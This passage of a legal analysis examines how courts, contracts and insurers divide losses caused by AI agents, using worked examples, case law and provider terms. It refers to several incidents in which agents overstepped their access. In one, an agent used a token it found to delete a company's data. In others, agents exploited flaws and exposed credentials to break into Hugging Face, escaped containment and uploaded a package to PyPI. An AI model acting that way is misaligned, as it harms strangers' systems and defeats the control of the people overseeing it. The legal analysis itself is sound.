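Once the victim has proved who was at fault, the court checks whether it can split the loss by cause. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* explains that courts divide damages when defendants caused distinct injuries or when there is a reasonable basis for dividing a single injury. If one deployer's agent deletes a company's orders and another deployer's agent deletes its email archive, each deployer is liable only for the damage its agent caused.

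A harm that the court cannot divide in this way is *indivisible*. Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, gives the example of *Capone v. Donovan* (1984), in which a patient claimed that three doctors had mishandled a broken arm. The court found no logical or practical way to determine how much of the injury each had caused. Similarly, the agent in the invented incident could not have corrupted the victim's systems without the model, the deployer's instructions and the host's cloud, so no company alone caused any part of the $20 million loss.

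The losses from some incidents can be partly divided by cause. The deletion would have caused PocketOS some disruption even with a perfect backup, but the company also lost three months of data because it had no recent one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportionment, the court would first separate these losses, if the evidence allows, and then assign shares of fault for each. PocketOS's failure to keep an outside backup would reduce its damages for the missing data but not for the initial disruption.

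A defendant may also argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. Courts usually reject this argument if the later act was part of the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable to an injured worker, because it should have protected the site against cars.

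By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not escape liability by pointing out that Modal's customer left an application open, since an agent with internet access is dangerous partly because other people leave systems open. The customer can argue more convincingly that it did not cause Hugging Face's loss, because the agents might easily have found another relay.

### The victim's share of the fault

When the victim was also careless, an American court usually assigns it a percentage of the fault and reduces its damages by that percentage. Under the *Restatement*, juries set the percentages without a formula, by considering how each party created the risk, including what it knew or intended, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. A victim that overlooked an old server is therefore likely to be assigned a smaller percentage than a company that ignored repeated warnings about its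 agents.

The effect of the victim's 20% share of fault in the invented incident would depend on the state. California would reduce the damages by 20%, and in principle would let a victim 90% at fault recover the other 10%. Most states bar a claim once the victim's share reaches 50% or, in some, exceeds it. Vandall lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as places where a victim's own negligence could bar the claim completely. They still generally follow that rule, so the victim could recover nothing in negligence there. Virginia's rule is particularly important because the state has so many data centres.

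States that bar claims once the victim's fault reaches a threshold also have to choose whose fault to compare it with. In *Elder v. Orluck* (1986), a Pennsylvania jury found the claimant 25% at fault, one defendant 60% and another 15%. The defendant at 15% argued that it owed nothing because the claimant was more at fault. The court disagreed and compared the claimant's fault with the defendants' combined fault. In a state that compared them individually, the hosting provider in the invented incident would not be liable, because its 10% is less than the victim's 20%.

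A jury may also want to assign part of the fault to the AI system, as some mock jurors did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. If the defendants owed only their own shares, assigning 10% to the agent would leave the victim $2 million short, because the agent has no money. The court should require the jury to divide that share among the people and companies responsible for the agent.

### When one defendant cannot pay

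The victim bears 20% of the loss, which leaves $16 million to recover. The developer's share is $6 million, the deployer's is $8 million and the hosting provider's is $2 million. But the deployer has only $3 million, so it cannot pay $5 million of its share.

In 2000, American states disagreed so much about who should bear such a shortfall that the *Restatement* did not choose a rule. Its volume on apportionment, by the American Law Institute (2000), sets out five "tracks". Track A is joint and several liability, and Track B is several liability. Track C starts with joint and several liability but reallocates any share that the victim cannot collect among the remaining parties, including a victim that was at fault. These three rules divide the $20 million loss as follows:

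| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Host pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $6 million | $3 million | $2 million | $9 million |
| Joint and several liability | $9.75 million | $3 million | $3.25 million | $4 million |
| Reallocation by fault | $8.5 million | $3 million | $2.83 million | $5.67 million |

The victim collects $11 million under several liability and bears the $5 million shortfall on top of its own $4 million share. Under joint and several liability, it collects the full $16 million. In the table, the developer and host are then assumed to split the missing $5 million three to one, in proportion to their fault.

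Under reallocation, the victim shares in that split. The developer, host and victim have 30%, 10% and 20% of the fault, so the victim bears a third of the missing $5 million, or about $1.67 million, on top of its original $4 million.

Track D makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 30%, the developer, at 30% of the fault, would have to cover the whole shortfall and pay $11 million. At 29%, it would pay about $6 million. One percentage point is too small a difference to justify such a large change, especially since juries cannot measure fault precisely.

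Some states have combined these rules. ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability* describes a 2005 West Virginia law that ended joint and several liability for defendants with 30% or less of the fault. If the victim had not received its money after six months, defendants with at least 10% of the fault could have to cover part of the unpaid share, unless they were no more at fault than the victim. In the invented incident, the developer would have taken on part of the deployer's missing share, while the host would have paid only its own $2 million.

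Track E distinguishes between types of damage, as California does. Under *Civil Code section 1431.2*, each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for emotional distress. Joint and several liability still applies to economic damages, which the statute defines as objectively verifiable monetary losses, including repair costs and loss of use of property. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the Supreme Court of California explained that voters adopted this rule in 1986 to modify the older one, under which any defendant at fault could owe all the damages.

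The split makes little difference to a company, because companies do not suffer emotional distress. All $20 million in the invented incident is lost trade, repair costs and money owed to customers, so the victim could collect the full $16 million in California. Section 1431.2 applies to claims for personal injury, property damage and wrongful death. If a court decided that corrupted data was not property, the older rule of joint and several liability would probably produce the same result.

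Other states let the victim recover less. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020) lists Colorado as having modified joint and several liability, and Colorado's general rule is that each defendant pays only its own share. Under Colorado law, the victim would probably collect only $11 million, $5 million less than in California.

The EU directive lets a claimant hold several liable companies jointly and severally responsible. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the companies owe, but the claimant's own fault can.

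### Contribution and settlement

Joint and several liability lets the victim choose whom to pursue. The victim could take the deployer's $3 million and collect the other $13 million from the developer, who would then seek contribution from the host. In the table above, the host's part is $3.25 million. But a court might limit it to the host's own $2 million, and the developer would then pay $11 million.

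States also differ in how they calculate contribution. According to an economic analysis on FindLaw, they usually divide the damages either by comparative fault or equally among the defendants. Under an equal split, the host would owe about $5.33 million of the $16 million, even though the jury assigned it much less fault than the others. Dividing by fault makes more sense for agents, since a host may have had only one brief chance to prevent the damage.

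Under a European rule for small software suppliers, a manufacturer that builds such a supplier's defective software into its product cannot recover damages from the supplier if it agreed in advance to waive that right. A large company selling an agent could therefore bear the whole cost of a defect in a start-up's component.

A defendant can avoid this uncertainty by settling early, but this may increase what the others owe. Suppose the developer in the invented incident settles with the victim for $5 million. In California, a good-faith settlement protects the developer from contribution claims and reduces the victim's claim against the other two companies by the amount paid. They then owe $11 million. Since the deployer can pay only $3 million, the host has to pay $8 million, despite being 10% at fault.

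The *Restatement* would reduce the claim by the developer's $6 million share instead of the $5 million it paid. The host would then pay $7 million, and the victim would lose the other $1 million because it had settled for less than the developer's share. This rule seems fairer to the host, which had no say in the settlement, but it makes early settlement riskier for the victim because nobody knows the shares before trial.

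Where liability is only several, another defendant's settlement does not normally reduce what the remaining defendants owe. In *Rashidi v. Moser* (2014), the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor could not deduct a hospital's settlement from the non-economic damages he owed, because several liability already protected him from paying the hospital's share.

### Which rule suits which case

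The usual argument against joint and several liability is that a defendant can pay much more than it deserves. Vandall describes *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), in which a woman was injured when her fiancé's vehicle hit hers on a Disney ride. The jury found her 14% at fault, him 85% and Disney 1%. They had since married, and Florida law did not let her recover from her husband, so Disney had to pay 86% of the damages, or about $75,000.

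Vandall thinks the case is rare and the *Restatement*'s response to it was an overreaction. He also argues that Disney could assess and reduce the ride's dangers, while a visitor could not. But a similar result could occur with agents. A hosting provider that was 1% at fault for responding slowly to a warning could have to pay nearly everything because the start-up that deployed the agent had gone bankrupt.

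Joint and several liability makes most sense when a developer and a deployer work together and harm an outsider. They chose each other, and the developer could have refused to supply a powerful agent to a company with no assets or insurance, but the victim had no such choice. Lior would hold everyone with substantial control over an agent jointly and severally liable. According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, the rule also makes a claim more valuable before trial because the victim has less to fear from one defendant's insolvency.

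Several liability is fairer to parties with a minor role and no real control, such as a free package registry or someone whose exposed account the agent used. They did not really choose the deployer and could not check its finances. A host that ignored a precise warning could have stopped the agent, so it should help cover the shortfall, but only for damage that happened after the warning.

Reallocation is appropriate when the victim made a serious mistake itself, particularly if it also chose to use the agent. PocketOS picked Cursor and Railway and left the token where the agent could find it. If one of the other companies could not pay, PocketOS could reasonably share the shortfall. It would be harder to justify asking the same of the company whose website happened to have the same name as Anthropic's invented target.

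### Whether a weak password counts as fault

That company's security may still have been poor, since Anthropic listed weak passwords among the basic weaknesses its models exploited. A defendant would argue that a business without strong passwords and multi-factor authentication has ignored inexpensive precautions against a well-known risk.

A company whose agent escapes by accident has usually been negligent, and comparative fault applies when both sides were careless, so the victim's weak password can reduce its damages. Many courts refuse to make that reduction when the defendant caused the harm intentionally. A burglar, for example, would not owe less because the door was unlocked. If the victim proves that a company deliberately sent an agent to break in, the weak password should not reduce the victim's damages.

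The weak password must also have been a cause of the loss, which it was not if the agent would have got in anyway. A capable agent can try many ways into a system. OpenAI's agents, for example, combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure. The defendant has to prove the victim's fault and has the agent's log, so it should have to show that a better password would probably have stopped the attack.

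The division of fault also depends on whose credentials were exposed. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents found belonged to Hugging Face's users, and a company is not automatically at fault for its customers' mistakes. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have caught them through monitoring, since they were in a public dataset on its own platform. OpenAI would then have to show that a reasonable platform would have found and disabled them in time.

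The effect of ignoring the victim's fault depends on the rule for missing shares. Suppose the victim's 20% in the invented incident is entirely for a weak password, and the court decides not to count that share. If the other companies' shares rise in proportion, the victim bears $7 million instead of $9 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it bears nothing instead of $4 million. Under reallocation, it bears nothing instead of about $5.67 million, because a victim without fault takes no part of the shortfall.

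If a weak password let the agent in, the victim should bear part of the loss, but usually a small share, because the deployer knew it was running an agent that might attack other systems, while the victim did not know the agent existed. A larger share would be reasonable if the victim stored sensitive data about other people, or had been warned about the same account and left the password unchanged.

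## How contracts move the loss between companies

The percentages of fault a court assigns determine what each company owes the victim, but the companies may have already agreed by contract to share the cost differently. Some clauses limit what a customer can recover from its supplier, which would matter in any claim by PocketOS against Cursor or Railway. Others require one company to pay claims that outsiders bring against another, so a supplier that a court finds largely at fault can end up paying nothing while its customer pays both shares.

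### Limits on a customer's claim

Suppose a retailer pays a developer $400,000 a year for access to a model and builds an agent on it. The agent deletes the retailer's order records. Restoring them costs $1 million, and the retailer loses $4 million in sales.

If the retailer sues, the developer will probably start with its *warranty disclaimer*, which removes promises about a product's quality that the law would otherwise imply. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the service "as is", with no promise that its outputs are accurate or error-free, and must decide for themselves whether a person should review an output before it is used. OpenAI goes slightly further in the May 2025 version of its business agreement by promising that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The retailer would have to show that the agent's behaviour contradicted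 that documentation. OpenAI accepts no liability at all for beta services, so it matters whether an agent feature was still in beta when it caused the damage.

The retailer then faces the exclusion of *consequential loss*, meaning loss that follows from the customer's particular circumstances rather than directly from the supplier's failure. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The mill stood idle, but the court refused to award its lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the new shaft.

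Lost sales sometimes count as a direct loss, so suppliers tend to name them in the exclusion. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, revenue and data. The retailer would lose its $4 million claim for missed sales, and Anthropic could argue that the $1 million restoration cost is also excluded, as a loss of data. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts such exclusions in the terms of 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

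Whatever remains is subject to the *liability cap*. Anthropic and OpenAI both set it at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the retailer could recover at most $400,000 of its $5 million loss. The cap depends on how much the customer uses the model, which may have little to do with how much damage an agent can do. A small business that spends $50 a month on an agent with access to its main database would have a cap of $600.

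Large customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, typically a multiple of the annual fees, because notifying their own customers and restoring records can cost far more than the service did. Neither developer's standard terms include a higher cap. If OpenAI breaches its promised security measures, the customer may claim lost profits, but the 12-month cap still applies.

OpenAI has revised its agreement since May 2025, and ConductAtlas (2026) dates the newer version to January 1, 2026. The main limits seem to remain. The agreement still excluded consequential losses in July 2026, and the version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, has the same 12-month cap.

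### Exceptions for gross negligence

Under OpenAI's agreement, neither the cap nor the consequential-loss exclusion applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. California courts define gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. Forgetting to check one setting is probably ordinary negligence, but repeatedly restarting an agent after warnings that it was deleting customers' data could be gross negligence.

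Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law permits. California law governs them for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), it held that a release signed by a parent could not excuse gross negligence at a city summer camp. It is less clear whether the 2007 ruling would defeat a cap agreed between two businesses, because a cap, unlike a release, still lets the customer recover something.

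A customer trying to overcome a liability cap needs the same evidence as an outside victim, such as records of alerts that the supplier's staff dismissed and safeguards they switched off. The supplier usually holds that evidence.

### Indemnities and the duty to defend

An *indemnity* covers claims by outsiders, whereas the limits above apply to the customer's own losses. If a stranger sues the developer over a deployer's agent, and the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer, the deployer pays whatever the stranger wins.

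Many contracts add a *duty to defend*, which obliges the deployer to pay for the developer's lawyers from the start. This can be expensive even if the claim fails. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a window manufacturer had promised to defend a home builder against homeowners' claims over its windows. A jury found the manufacturer not negligent, but the Supreme Court of California still required it to contribute to the builder's legal costs.

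The company that pays for the defence normally also controls it. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer that has to defend Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy, though Anthropic can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing. This could be awkward after an agent causes damage. The customer's best argument for itself may be that the model was badly trained, but its lawyers could hardly argue that while also defending Anthropic.

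### What the standard terms cover

AI developers indemnify their customers mainly against intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the customer's authorised use of the service, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property rights. OpenAI makes a similar promise about its services, and extends it to output for some products. Neither promise covers the loss to a third party whose database an agent has deleted.

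Even the intellectual property promises may be worth less to a company that runs agents. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, and an agent usually connects a model to other companies' software. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude claims over output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Customers' promises to the developers are broader in one important respect. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must defend and indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications, even if the customer was not careless. An agent that a deployer builds on OpenAI's model is such an application, so the clause would probably cover an outsider's claim over a break-in.

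Anthropic's version is narrower, applying to claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy and certain other rules. Anthropic could argue that everything an agent sends to the model is an input, including the files it reads along the way. The customer would answer that the third party's claim is about what the model did in response. The customer's reading seems more natural, since the clause mentions inputs but not outputs. Anthropic could also rely on its usage policy, which forbids breaking into computer systems, but a court would then have to decide whether a customer violates that policy when its agent attacks someone without being asked to.

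A rule that OpenAI has added, which ConductAtlas dates to September 30, makes users "responsible for actions" that OpenAI's agents take on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. The rule is not itself an indemnity, but a business that failed to supervise an agent would arguably have breached its agreement, and OpenAI's indemnity also covers claims related to use that breaches the agreement. The business could reply that an agent that breaks into a stranger's systems is no longer acting on the business's behalf.

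AWS's standard customer agreement has long followed a similar pattern. The customer indemnifies AWS against outsiders' claims over the customer's use of the cloud, and AWS indemnifies the customer against certain intellectual property claims. AWS otherwise caps its liability at 12 months' fees for the service concerned.

| Who pays | Who is protected | Outsiders' claims covered | Limit on the promise | Damage by an agent to a stranger |
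|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer | Intellectual property | None | Not covered |
| Customer | Anthropic | Customer's inputs, or use that breaks certain rules | None | Arguable |
| OpenAI | Customer | Intellectual property | None | Not covered |
| Customer | OpenAI | Customer's applications or content, or use that breaches the agreement | None | Probably covered |
| AWS | Customer | Intellectual property | None | Not covered |
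| Customer | AWS | Customer's use of the cloud | None | Probably covered |

The 12-month caps do not apply to these indemnities. A deployer that spent $10,000 on a model could therefore recover at most $10,000 from the developer for its own losses, but owe the developer millions for a third party's claim.

A deployer may also make the same kind of promise to several companies. In March 2024, customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service Vertex had a direct contract with Anthropic (2024), in addition to whatever they had agreed with Google. If a victim sued both suppliers, both could seek reimbursement from the deployer.

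Some customers can refuse these terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising to pay unlimited sums. The agreement also lifts the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. A large company may be able to negotiate similar changes.

### Indemnity for a company's own negligence

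The customer indemnities in these contracts do not expressly state whether they apply when the developer was negligent. Whether they do is likely to be the main dispute after a break-in, because a developer that was not at fault would usually owe the victim nothing and would have only its own legal costs to pass on to the customer.

Courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly requires it, and Texas has a strict rule. In *Ethyl v. Daniel Construction* (1987), a contractor's injured employee sued Ethyl, the company that had hired the contractor. Ethyl wanted the contractor to cover the claim under a general indemnity. The Supreme Court of Texas ruled against Ethyl because a contract must state specifically that an indemnity covers the protected party's own negligence.

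California's rule is more flexible. Its courts have usually read a general indemnity as covering a company that failed to notice or prevent a danger, but not a company that actively created it. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the state's Supreme Court treated that distinction as a guide and gave more weight to the circumstances and what the parties had intended.

This approach would favour a hosting provider that was slow to notice an attack over a developer that carelessly trained a model to ignore limits, because the host failed to prevent a danger while the developer helped to create one. The deployer might have to reimburse the host but not the developer, even though the two clauses had the same wording.

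Anthropic's terms release the customer from its promise to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. Negligence is not on the list, so Anthropic could argue that the customer must cover it. The customer could argue that leaving negligence off a list of exceptions is not a clear promise to pay for it. The customer's argument is stronger, particularly because it did not write the terms. But the terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter, which is meant to stop courts from resolving doubts against Anthropic.

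### Why the caps do not bind a stranger

A customer that agrees to a liability cap accepts a limit on its claims in return for a service, usually at a price that reflects the limit. The cap does not limit claims by strangers, who neither agreed to it nor received anything in return. The US Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty." If two companies could privately agree to cap what they owed to everyone else, they could run a dangerous agent and make their victims bear the cost.

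Clauses in OpenAI's customer contracts that send disputes to private arbitration would not stop Hugging Face from taking a claim over the July break-in to an ordinary court. The EU's new product liability directive also prevents companies from using a contract to limit what the directive requires them to pay an injured person.

An agent may attack a company that also pays for the same developer's model, as many companies do. The victim's own contract may then cap the developer's liability, depending on its wording. OpenAI's cap limits liability "under the agreement", which is hard to apply to an attack unrelated to the victim's own use of the service. Anthropic's cap is broader, covering any damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including damages for negligence. The victim could still fairly argue that the attack would have happened even if it had never been a customer.

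An insurer can also be bound by a contract it did not sign. If it pays a customer's loss and then pursues the supplier, it takes over the customer's claim, subject to any liability cap in the customer's contract with the supplier. That cap does not apply if the insurer paid someone who had no contract with the supplier.

The caps therefore do not protect a developer from claims by the victims of a runaway agent. Its contractual protection is the deployer's indemnity, which protects the developer only up to the amount the deployer can pay.

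### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest current dispute over a liability cap after a software failure is between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike, and it does not involve an AI agent. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused their help.

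Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. Before Delta sued, a lawyer for CrowdStrike wrote that the company's liability under the contract should be less than $10 million (Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024)). If that is right, Delta could recover less than 2% of the $500 million it claims to have lost.

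Delta pleaded several claims outside the contract. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. She dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

The gross negligence claim is the most direct threat to the cap. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge held this was enough for the claim to proceed at such an early stage, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". Joseph Swanson, one of the lawyers TechTarget interviewed, expected a finding of gross negligence to free Delta from the cap. Georgia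 courts also generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence.

But Delta failed to persuade the judge that the *economic loss rule* didn't apply. This rule generally stops a company from using tort law to recover losses that its contract already governs. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, she reasoned that two sophisticated businesses could have avoided the rule through their contract if they had wanted to.

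To get past that rule, Delta needs a duty independent of the contract. By CrowdStrike's account of the ruling, reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies. CrowdStrike has an interest in making the ruling sound narrow, but courts rarely find such a relationship in an ordinary business deal, so relying on one is a real weakness in Delta's case.

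The trespass claim is especially relevant to agents. Delta says that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* describes the route as an alleged unauthorised back door. If an agent exceeded the limits a customer had set, the customer could similarly argue that the supplier had permission to enter its systems but not to do what the agent did. This argument would be harder to win than Delta's, because CrowdStrike's staff deliberately released the update, while an agent may exceed its permissions without anyone at the supplier knowing.

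The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the cap limits Delta's damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer still expected any remaining claims to be capped or to fail. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, warned in Security Management that contracts like this often leave the claimant with "a nominal victory in court".

The same could happen between Anthropic and Irregular. Their contract is not public, but Kolochenko notes that most cybersecurity vendors cap or exclude such damages. If Irregular did so, Anthropic might recover little from it, even if a court blamed Irregular for much of the harm to the companies that Claude broke into.

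### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities given by the company. This is consistent with Anthropic's standard terms, which exempt its intellectual property promise from the 12-month limit. Customers with more bargaining power may have obtained broader promises, which would give investors more reason to worry.

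Intellectual property claims alone can be very large. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic was paying for its own conduct, not honouring an indemnity, but one popular model could expose thousands of customers to similar claims at once.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over what they leave out, so the warning is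 not a forecast. But it shows that a victim of a very large incident could not count on Anthropic's insurers to pay in full.

### The invented incident after the contracts

Under several liability, the victim in the invented incident bears $9 million, because the deployer can pay only $3 million of its $8 million share.

The deployer had promised to indemnify the developer and the host for claims arising from its use of their services. If those promises covered the other companies' own negligence, and the deployer had enough money, it would reimburse both and bear the full $16 million.

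| Company | Share of the loss set by the court | Final loss if the deployer can pay everything | Final loss if the deployer has only $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $6 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| Deployer | $8 million | $16 million | $3 million |
| Hosting provider | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| Victim | $4 million | $4 million | $9 million |

The deployer has paid its $3 million to the victim and has nothing left to reimburse the developer or the host as it promised, so the contracts don't change any company's final loss.

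The wording of the promises would matter much more if the deployer were solvent. If a court read them as covering the host's failure to notice the attack but not the developer's careless training, the deployer would pay $10 million and the developer would still pay its $6 million share. If the court required an express mention of negligence and found none, the deployer would pay only its own $8 million.

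The indemnities cannot bind the victim, who did not agree to them, but they could still hurt it if the deployer went bankrupt before paying anyone, because the developer and the host would have claims on the same money. Suppose the bankruptcy court divided the $3 million in proportion to what the deployer owed: $8 million to the victim, $6 million to the developer and $2 million to the host. The victim would receive $1.5 million from the deployer instead of $3 million, and the other $1.5 million would go to the developer and the host, even though the trial court had found both at fault.

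A developer that wants to be sure the deployer can pay an indemnity can check the deployer's finances before supplying the model, or require the deployer to buy insurance. The insurance may not cover the indemnity, because many liability policies exclude liability that the insured took on only by contract.

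## Which insurance policies respond, and what they exclude

The exclusion for liability taken on by contract is one of several terms that can stop an insurer from paying after an agent causes a loss. But an exclusion only matters if the policy would otherwise cover the loss. A company that uses agents usually has several policies, and each covers a different kind of event:

| Policy | What it normally pays for | The company's agent deletes the company's own data | The company's agent damages a stranger's systems |
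|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses from a security breach, and sometimes from an accidental system failure | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that the company's technology or services were faulty | No | Possibly, if the agent was part of a service the company sells |
| General liability | Claims for injury, damage to physical property and offences such as defamation | No | Only if the damage is physical and no AI exclusion applies |
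| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that the company's leaders mismanaged it or misled investors | Only a later claim against its leaders | Only a later claim against its leaders |
| AI policy | Events that the policy names | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Insurers are reluctant to say in advance which policy pays for what. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM. The report gives four examples of AI losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. It states that each triggers different policies, but does not match the examples to the policies.

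### The victim's cyber policy

Lost business is often the largest part of a cyber insurance claim, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Most policies pay only if there has been a specific security event, such as unauthorised access to the company's systems.

A company in Hugging Face's position meets that requirement easily, because an outsider entered its systems without permission. It does not normally have to identify the intruder or prove fault, so its insurer could pay before the company knew whose agents were responsible.

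Claims Journal reports that companies are debating whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. If a policy referred to an intrusion by a "person", an insurer could argue that an agent is not one. That argument seems weak because cyber insurers have covered self-copying viruses for years, even though nobody chooses each computer such a virus infects. American courts also tend to interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer.

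The victim still bears part of the loss. It pays the retention, and cover for lost business usually starts only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. The policy's limit may also be well below the loss.

### An agent that already has access

PocketOS would have more trouble with a cyber claim, because the agent that deleted its data was its own. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that the wording of cyber policies assumes an intruder. The agent used a valid token, so there was no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger the policy. Salangsang adds that cover becomes less likely as a company gives its AI more autonomy.

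PocketOS could reasonably reply that it created the token to manage domain names and never gave it to the agent. Cyber policies often cover a dishonest employee who misuses access to the company's systems, and PocketOS could argue that an agent using a token it found in an unrelated file is similar. The insurer would answer that the token permitted the deletion and that an agent is not an employee. The result would depend on whether the policy defined unauthorised access by what the credentials allowed or by what the company had approved.

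Claims Journal describes a more difficult case, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company authorised the agent's original access, but probably not everything that followed. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses caused by agents, but that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and may involve no unauthorised use of credentials. He has an interest in finding gaps in cyber policies, but the PocketOS accident supports his point.

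Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, often as an optional extra. This cover suits a runaway agent better because it doesn't require a break-in. But the policy may list the accidents it covers, such as a programming error or a mistake by the company's staff, and an agent's decision may not fit any of them.

In September, the insurer Beazley added more specific AI cover to its cyber policies. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) reports that the policies now expressly cover income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system because of performance problems, as well as allegations that a company's use of AI unintentionally broke regulations.

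A retailer that switched off a malfunctioning ordering agent might therefore recover its lost sales without proving a break-in. The shutdown provision would be less useful to PocketOS, whose business stopped because the data was gone, not because it had switched off the agent. It might not help with a pause in training like OpenAI's either, since a model in training usually earns no income yet.

### An agent that attacks someone else

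The network security liability section of the deployer's cyber policy may also pay claims by outsiders. In 2025, Erin Kenneally, a lawyer who specialises in AI risk, asked whether it would pay if customers sued over AI agents that had accessed systems without authorisation, destroyed data or sent malicious code. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, connects her question to the Anthropic incidents, in which the victims were strangers.

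Network security liability typically covers harm to others that results from a failure of the insured's own security. A common example is a hacker stealing the insured's customer data. Many policies also cover malicious code that spreads from the insured's network, and the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI fits that description fairly well. An agent that logs in to a stranger's database is harder to fit under this coverage, because nobody has broken into the insured's systems.

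If a policy required a breach of the insured's own systems, OpenAI would have a better argument for coverage than Anthropic. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI ran, before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's test machines already had an open internet connection, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic would have to persuade its insurer that failing to contain a model is itself a security failure. It would be odd for coverage to depend on how well the insured had contained the agent, since the victim suffers the same damage either way.

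### Technology errors and omissions

Technology companies usually buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that their negligence caused a product or service to fail. If PocketOS sued Cursor over guardrails that did not work, Cursor would claim under this policy. The policy would be less likely to cover a stranger's claim against a company that used an agent only for its own bookkeeping, because that company was not providing a technology service.

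Li uses hypothetical examples to show which losses fall under cyber policies and which fall under errors and omissions (E&O) policies. An agent that leaks its login details causes a cyber loss, while one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes an E&O loss. If two agents share a task and one reveals confidential information about its owner's clients, either policy might apply.

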